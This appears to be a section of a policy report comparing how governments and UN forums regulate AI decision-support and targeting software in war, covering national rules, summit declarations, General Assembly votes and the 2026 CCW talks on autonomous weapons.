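The least important difference between these positions is the adjective each government uses for human control. A commander could approve a target in 43 seconds under "meaningful", "sufficient" or "appropriate" human control, because no government on this list has published a minimum time or a test of what the commander must know. Britain combines two of these terms, defining its policy as meaningful human control "exercised through context-appropriate human involvement". The MOD explains that the need for a person to step in follows from that person's legal duties. This is sensible, but those duties come from the law of war, which sets no minimum time either.

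Governments differ substantively in which systems their rules cover. A British team building a planning tool must record its provenance data, rate its risks and state who is responsible, whereas an American team can argue that the most detailed directive does not apply. Two other substantive differences are the Dutch idea of control from the choice of target onwards and the effort by Japan and France to avoid depending on one foreign supplier. India's focus on testing the product could prove as important as any of these if the evaluators have the power to reject a system.

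The positions also differ in legal force. All the countries described here except India and Israel are parties to Additional Protocol I, so they must review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers advisory software. Germany's Soldiers Act is also law. JSP 936 is an order to the ministry's staff, and ministers can change it without a vote in Parliament. Japan's vision, Canada's strategy, France's three principles and China's position paper are mainly statements of intent.

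Binding rules are not always followed more closely than non-binding ones. China and Russia have the same treaty duty to review weapons as the Netherlands, and the treaty does not require any of them to publish the results. Britain's directive is weaker in law, but it has led to a public report that discloses gaps. Britain is also not rushing to bind other countries. When asked in October 2026 how Britain was working with partners to regulate military AI, Foreign Office minister Uma Kumaran spoke of building understanding and reducing risks but did not mention a treaty, according to UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026).

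The table gives each government's public position. "Little specific" means that the government's main public statements on military AI contain little detail on the point. Secret orders may contain more.

| Country | Data | Who answers | Human role | How compliance is checked | Main status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Provenance and version control compulsory; accuracy recommended | Commanders for strikes; named senior officers for procedures | Meaningful control through context-appropriate involvement | Risk ratings and annual internal statements | Binding on ministry staff |
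| Japan | National control of critical data | Humans, who hold "ultimate command and responsibility" | Judge, and do not accept advice blindly | Reviews of high-risk equipment in development | Policy, with guidelines |
| France | Sensitive data kept under national control | The chain of command | Sufficient control | Ministry bodies; ethics committee only advises | Intent |
| Germany | Little specific | Superiors, for their orders | Control over lethal force | Weapons reviews | Statute on responsibility; the rest mostly policy |
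| Netherlands | Little specific; Hawija exposed reliance on allies | The chain of command | Meaningful control across the whole targeting process | Weapons reviews | Policy |
| Canada | Better data management planned | The chain of command | Little specific for advisory software | Civilian rules left out national security systems | Intent |
| China | Secure data, with limits on military use | Humans, as ultimate bearers of responsibility | Control, with power to suspend | Self-restraint | Intent |
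| Russia | Little specific | Human commanders | Control in a form each state chooses | By the state itself | Intent |
| India | Reliability, fairness and privacy criteria | Not among the five principles | Not among the five principles | Evaluation of the software | Guidelines |
| Israel | Little specific | Commanders | Independent examination by analysts | Military lawyers and fact-finders | Internal orders, mostly unpublished |

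## What have states agreed at the United Nations and the military AI summits?

States have endorsed several voluntary texts on military AI that can apply to decision support, but no treaty deals with it specifically. At summits, and in a declaration led by the United States, willing governments endorse non-binding texts. In the UN General Assembly, every member has a vote and a majority can adopt a resolution, but resolutions on such subjects are only recommendations. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, lets its 128 parties write binding rules, but any one of them can block a decision, and the relevant talks concern autonomous weapons.

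### A declaration that lost its sponsor

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued the final version that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Israel, but China, Russia and India had not. The State Department said the declaration covered decision support and intelligence software as well as weapons.

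One of the declaration's ten measures deals directly with trust. It calls for states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Including those who approve its use is sensible, since a commander who never opens Maven may still authorise the strikes it proposes. But the declaration sets no test of whether the training works, so a government could count the officers who took a course without checking whether they caught more of the software's mistakes afterwards. The nine-country aircraft experiment suggests that a short introduction might even increase reliance on AI.

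The declaration calls for data sources and documentation that defence staff can audit, much like the Pentagon's principle on traceability. It also calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses of AI and for forces to operate AI within a responsible human chain of command. It does not require a person to approve each strike. The February draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

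In March 2024 the endorsing states met in Maryland and formed working groups on assurance, accountability and oversight. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, despite considerable support among like-minded states. The suspension does not withdraw the US endorsement, and allies can still follow the ten measures. But without a convenor, governments have lost a place to compare how they train people and what the training achieves. Those comparisons might have made a vague commitment useful.

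### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which also include companies and researchers. Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the "call to action" from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. Israel took part but did not endorse it. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a longer "blueprint for action".

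| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Mechanisms to govern data quality, from the early design phase onwards | Further work on rules for collecting, storing, sharing and deleting data |
| Trust | Staff should understand the systems and the consequences of their limits | Staff should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust the output |
| Human control | Safeguards and human oversight that allow for people's limited time and capacity | Appropriate human involvement, including in the use of force |
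| Accountability | People remain responsible and accountable | The same, and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine |

The Hague text has the more useful sentence on human control, because it covers the possibility that people run out of time. An officer with 43 seconds for each target could cite it when asking for more reviewers. The Seoul text is weaker on trust than it first appears. Staff who can trace an output to a six-year-old report should often trust that output less, so the goal should be calibrated trust.

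Support fell sharply at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 80 participating states signed its recommendations, as Ermert (2026) reports in *Struggle for Rules for AI Use in War*. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China declined. The recommendations affirm human responsibility and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They also encourage states to share information about national oversight where security allows.

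Signatures fell from 61 to 35, perhaps because governments were reluctant to make more practical commitments, or because the United States' refusal to sign made it easier for others to stay out. The document's content alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because it adds little to what many of the countries that did not sign had already endorsed. Kenya has announced that it will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

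### What the General Assembly voted for

For years, multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace and Security*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the resolution as a landmark because it went beyond weapon systems. The resolution passed by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against it.

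Resolution 79/239 affirms that international law applies to military AI systems from design to disposal. It asked the secretary-general to collect states' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons, and he published them in 2025. The resolution sets no standard for data or training and does not define human control.

A year later, the sponsors brought a second resolution, 80/58, which the Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations press summary. This time the United States joined Russia, North Korea and Burundi in voting against. American diplomats argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would be a gross violation of national sovereignty. The resolution's main practical result was a three-day discussion, so they were objecting more to the UN working on the subject at all than to a particular rule.

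Votes in the Assembly can be misleading, because a government may reject a resolution whose principle it accepts. In the same session, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France and the United States voted against, although all three had publicly promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

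A third Dutch and Korean resolution followed in autumn 2026, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* on the South Korean government's website. The report appeared around the start of November, so it probably refers to the committee vote, which comes before the vote in the full Assembly. The report links the resolution to a "structured dialogue", which would be more regular than a single meeting but less formal than treaty negotiations.

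### Three days in Geneva

The meeting that resolution 80/58 set up took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, opened it to all member states, the Red Cross, researchers, campaigners and industry. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Participants discussed software that recommends courses of action to commanders, and US forces' use of Maven in Iran.

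Many participants warned that faster decisions could lead to unintended escalation and more civilian deaths. Their proposals included a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, information exchanges, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on what to do but largely agreed to keep talking.

India's ambassador said that accountability for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", according to NDTV. India evidently accepts this idea, although its framework for trustworthy military AI has no principle on it.

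Human Rights Watch went much further in its briefing for the meeting. It wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states have rules on data, human control and traceability. The case for a moratorium is that errors at the speed of AI-supported targeting can kill many people before governments agree on a standard. But the word "basis" is vague enough that a commander could say a decision was based on the database behind an AI proposal rather than on the proposal itself.

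Human Rights Watch also argues more narrowly in the same briefing that an army that chooses to shorten the time for precautions cannot then use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument may prove more useful, and it is most persuasive for fixed sites, because attacks on them could wait.

Others wanted states to look beyond the law of war. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) stresses that human rights law applies in peace as well as in war, and throughout an AI system's life. This matters for decision support because an army may collect phone records or track people's movements years before it uses the data to propose targets, and the law of war may not yet apply to that surveillance.

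### Why the weapons talks cover only part of the problem

The CCW's group of experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2016 and has met formally since 2017. Its mandate covers only these weapons, so the talks normally exclude a program that suggests targets if an officer must approve each one, even if the officer approves them all.

The two subjects still overlap. The group's 2025 draft asked states to reduce "automation bias" in the people who operate autonomous weapons. Training to reduce this bias could also help someone who reviews target lists. But the draft would not have required an army to train the intelligence staff who prepare those lists, and it would not have helped anyone find an outdated entry in a target database.

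Connecting advisory software to other systems can also bring it closer to the scope of the talks. In some experimental programmes, software that spots a target can automatically point a weapon at it, leaving the operator only to fire. If an engineer then removes the operator's step, the combined system becomes an autonomous weapon, although the recognition software has not changed. An agreement limited to autonomous weapons could therefore come to cover software that it previously did not.

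In early September 2026 the expert group adopted a report by consensus. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reports the Dutch government's view that this was a breakthrough towards global rules. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, cites a report based on unnamed sources that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the last 15 hours. They removed a requirement that forces operate AI weapons in a "predictable and reliable" manner, according to the same account. Both accounts may be right, since states often have to make such deletions to reach consensus.

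The same thing happened on a larger scale in November, when the CCW's parties held a review conference to decide what the group should do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, and he follows the text in detail through the final night.

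The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle whether it would be binding. On Friday afternoon, the proposal had been for a "framework protocol". By 2 a.m., it called for an unspecified "instrument" with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the verb "negotiate", and both were removed by 3:30 a.m.

Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes this as a softened agreement to extend the discussions by two years. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but allowed that the glass might be half empty. Her praise has some basis, because the previous mandate called only for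 "elements" of an instrument, and the new one calls for the instrument itself. But the new mandate will not produce a binding text unless Russia and the United States both accept one, and it does not extend the talks to decision support.

### What carries over from autonomous weapons

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, compares the two kinds of system. It finds that a decade of debate about autonomous weapons has produced lessons that governments can reuse for decision support software.

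The first is that the law lets people use machines to inform their judgements as long as they keep enough agency to meet their own legal duties. Diplomats who start from this can skip years of argument about whether a machine can be responsible and ask what a reviewer needs to challenge its output. Accountability measures also carry over, including clear chains of command, audit trails and ways to investigate harm. Both kinds of system can be hard to explain and are the work of many people, so investigators will need similar records.

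An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can kill someone at once, while advisory software that makes the same mistake does harm only if a person acts on it. Requiring a human decision ought to make advisory software safer, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can reduce that decision to a formality.

Advisory software can also influence every stage of the process, from setting objectives to assessing the damage, while an autonomous weapon operates only during an attack. An error in an early stage may be very hard to trace by the time someone approves a strike. Blanchard and Bruun think this needs more research, along with the surveillance that feeds such systems and their use in decisions about prisoners of war.

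Autonomous weapons and decision-support software also raise different legal questions. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful, and the risk is that the scene changes before the weapon strikes. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun emphasise how far a person may rely on the software's output when judging whether an attack is lawful.

This contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified, because advice can also go out of date, as it did at Minab, over years instead of hours. Diplomats have spent years discussing how long an autonomous weapon may search before its user's judgement is out of date. They could usefully also discuss how long an entry in a target database can be relied on.

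Blanchard and Bruun also consider where and how the software is used. A tool that recommends targets poses less danger to civilians when the targets are ships in open sea than when they are in a city. An army can reduce the risk further by requiring staff to verify outputs at several stages and by deciding who may authorise a strike. These measures are easier to write into national rules than into a treaty definition of decision support, which would have to distinguish targeting programs from ordinary software such as a spreadsheet.

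### A new forum, the old talks or national rules

Most states at the June meeting wanted a new process at the UN, according to Just Security, and many favoured a working group open to every member. The Netherlands and South Korea have led the effort, and China supports it. Such a group could cover data, target lists and intelligence as well as the final strike. It could also learn from civilian fields such as health care, where people also decide when to rely on a program's advice. Several states suggested that the group start with specific subjects, such as how to design systems responsibly.

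Small foreign ministries would have little time or expertise to spare for a new forum, because they already attend UN working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons. A new forum could also produce rules that conflict with those on autonomous weapons. Suppose it required a person to examine the evidence behind each target, while the CCW accepted general limits that a commander sets in advance. A drone that can operate either way would fall under both standards, and its operator would have an incentive to choose the looser one. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that the two processes share their findings to avoid such conflicts.

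The voting rule may matter more than the forum. If the Assembly set up a group that could decide by majority, Russia and the United States could not stop it from adopting a text, but they could ignore the result. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might persuade them to take part, since each could block anything it disliked. The November conference shows how damaging that concession can be. Majorities have gone ahead without the great powers before, as with the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on decision support would leave out the United States, which used Maven in Iran, but could still bind many of its allies.

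States could also add decision support to the CCW talks. Blanchard and Bruun give two arguments for this: the diplomats already know the law and the problems of human control, and states would not have to create a new institution. But the talks have mostly avoided focusing on any one technology, and some experts count even landmines as autonomous weapons. Discussions this broad could easily miss problems specific to AI, such as those with training data. Adding every kind of decision support would also make the subject unmanageable, while adding only the software closest to a weapon would leave out the target database.

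This option has little visible support. Even Human Rights Watch, which campaigns on both subjects, asks for a treaty on autonomous weapons and separate steps on AI that supports decisions. The case for the option is even weaker after November, because a wider mandate would give reluctant states more to object to before the 2028 deadline.

Each country could also set its own rules and share good practice with others. This option is closest to the position of the United States, which rejects UN governance of AI but keeps its own policies. Russia told the June meeting that it would accept a dialogue if it worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It proposed holding the dialogue in the UN Disarmament Commission, which could write practical guiding principles. The offer may not have been entirely serious, because American objections had kept the commission from meeting formally in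 2026.

National rules can be more detailed than any text that 193 states could accept, and a ministry can change them quickly when a test reveals a problem. But a government that most needs restraint can write itself the loosest rules and keep them secret. Shared good practice helps only if it specifically mentions decision support. Blanchard and Bruun caution that general texts on military AI will probably be too abstract to address the particular risks of decision support.

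UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security in June 2026, and its director says that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all funded it, as ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports. If so, the United States is helping to pay for research on a subject it refuses to discuss in the General Assembly. UNIDIR is also writing voluntary guidelines for companies that build military AI.

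These options can be combined, and national rules with shared testing look like the best place to start because they do not need the consent of every military power. Human Rights Watch has doubts about voluntary texts, but it also wants states to develop common practice on testing and legal reviews. A few willing governments could agree to plant the same kinds of error in their exercises and record what share their reviewers caught, then publish the method and exchange the results in confidence. If the reviewers missed most of the errors, the case for binding limits would be much stronger, and the governments could present that case in Nairobi to the companies that build the software.
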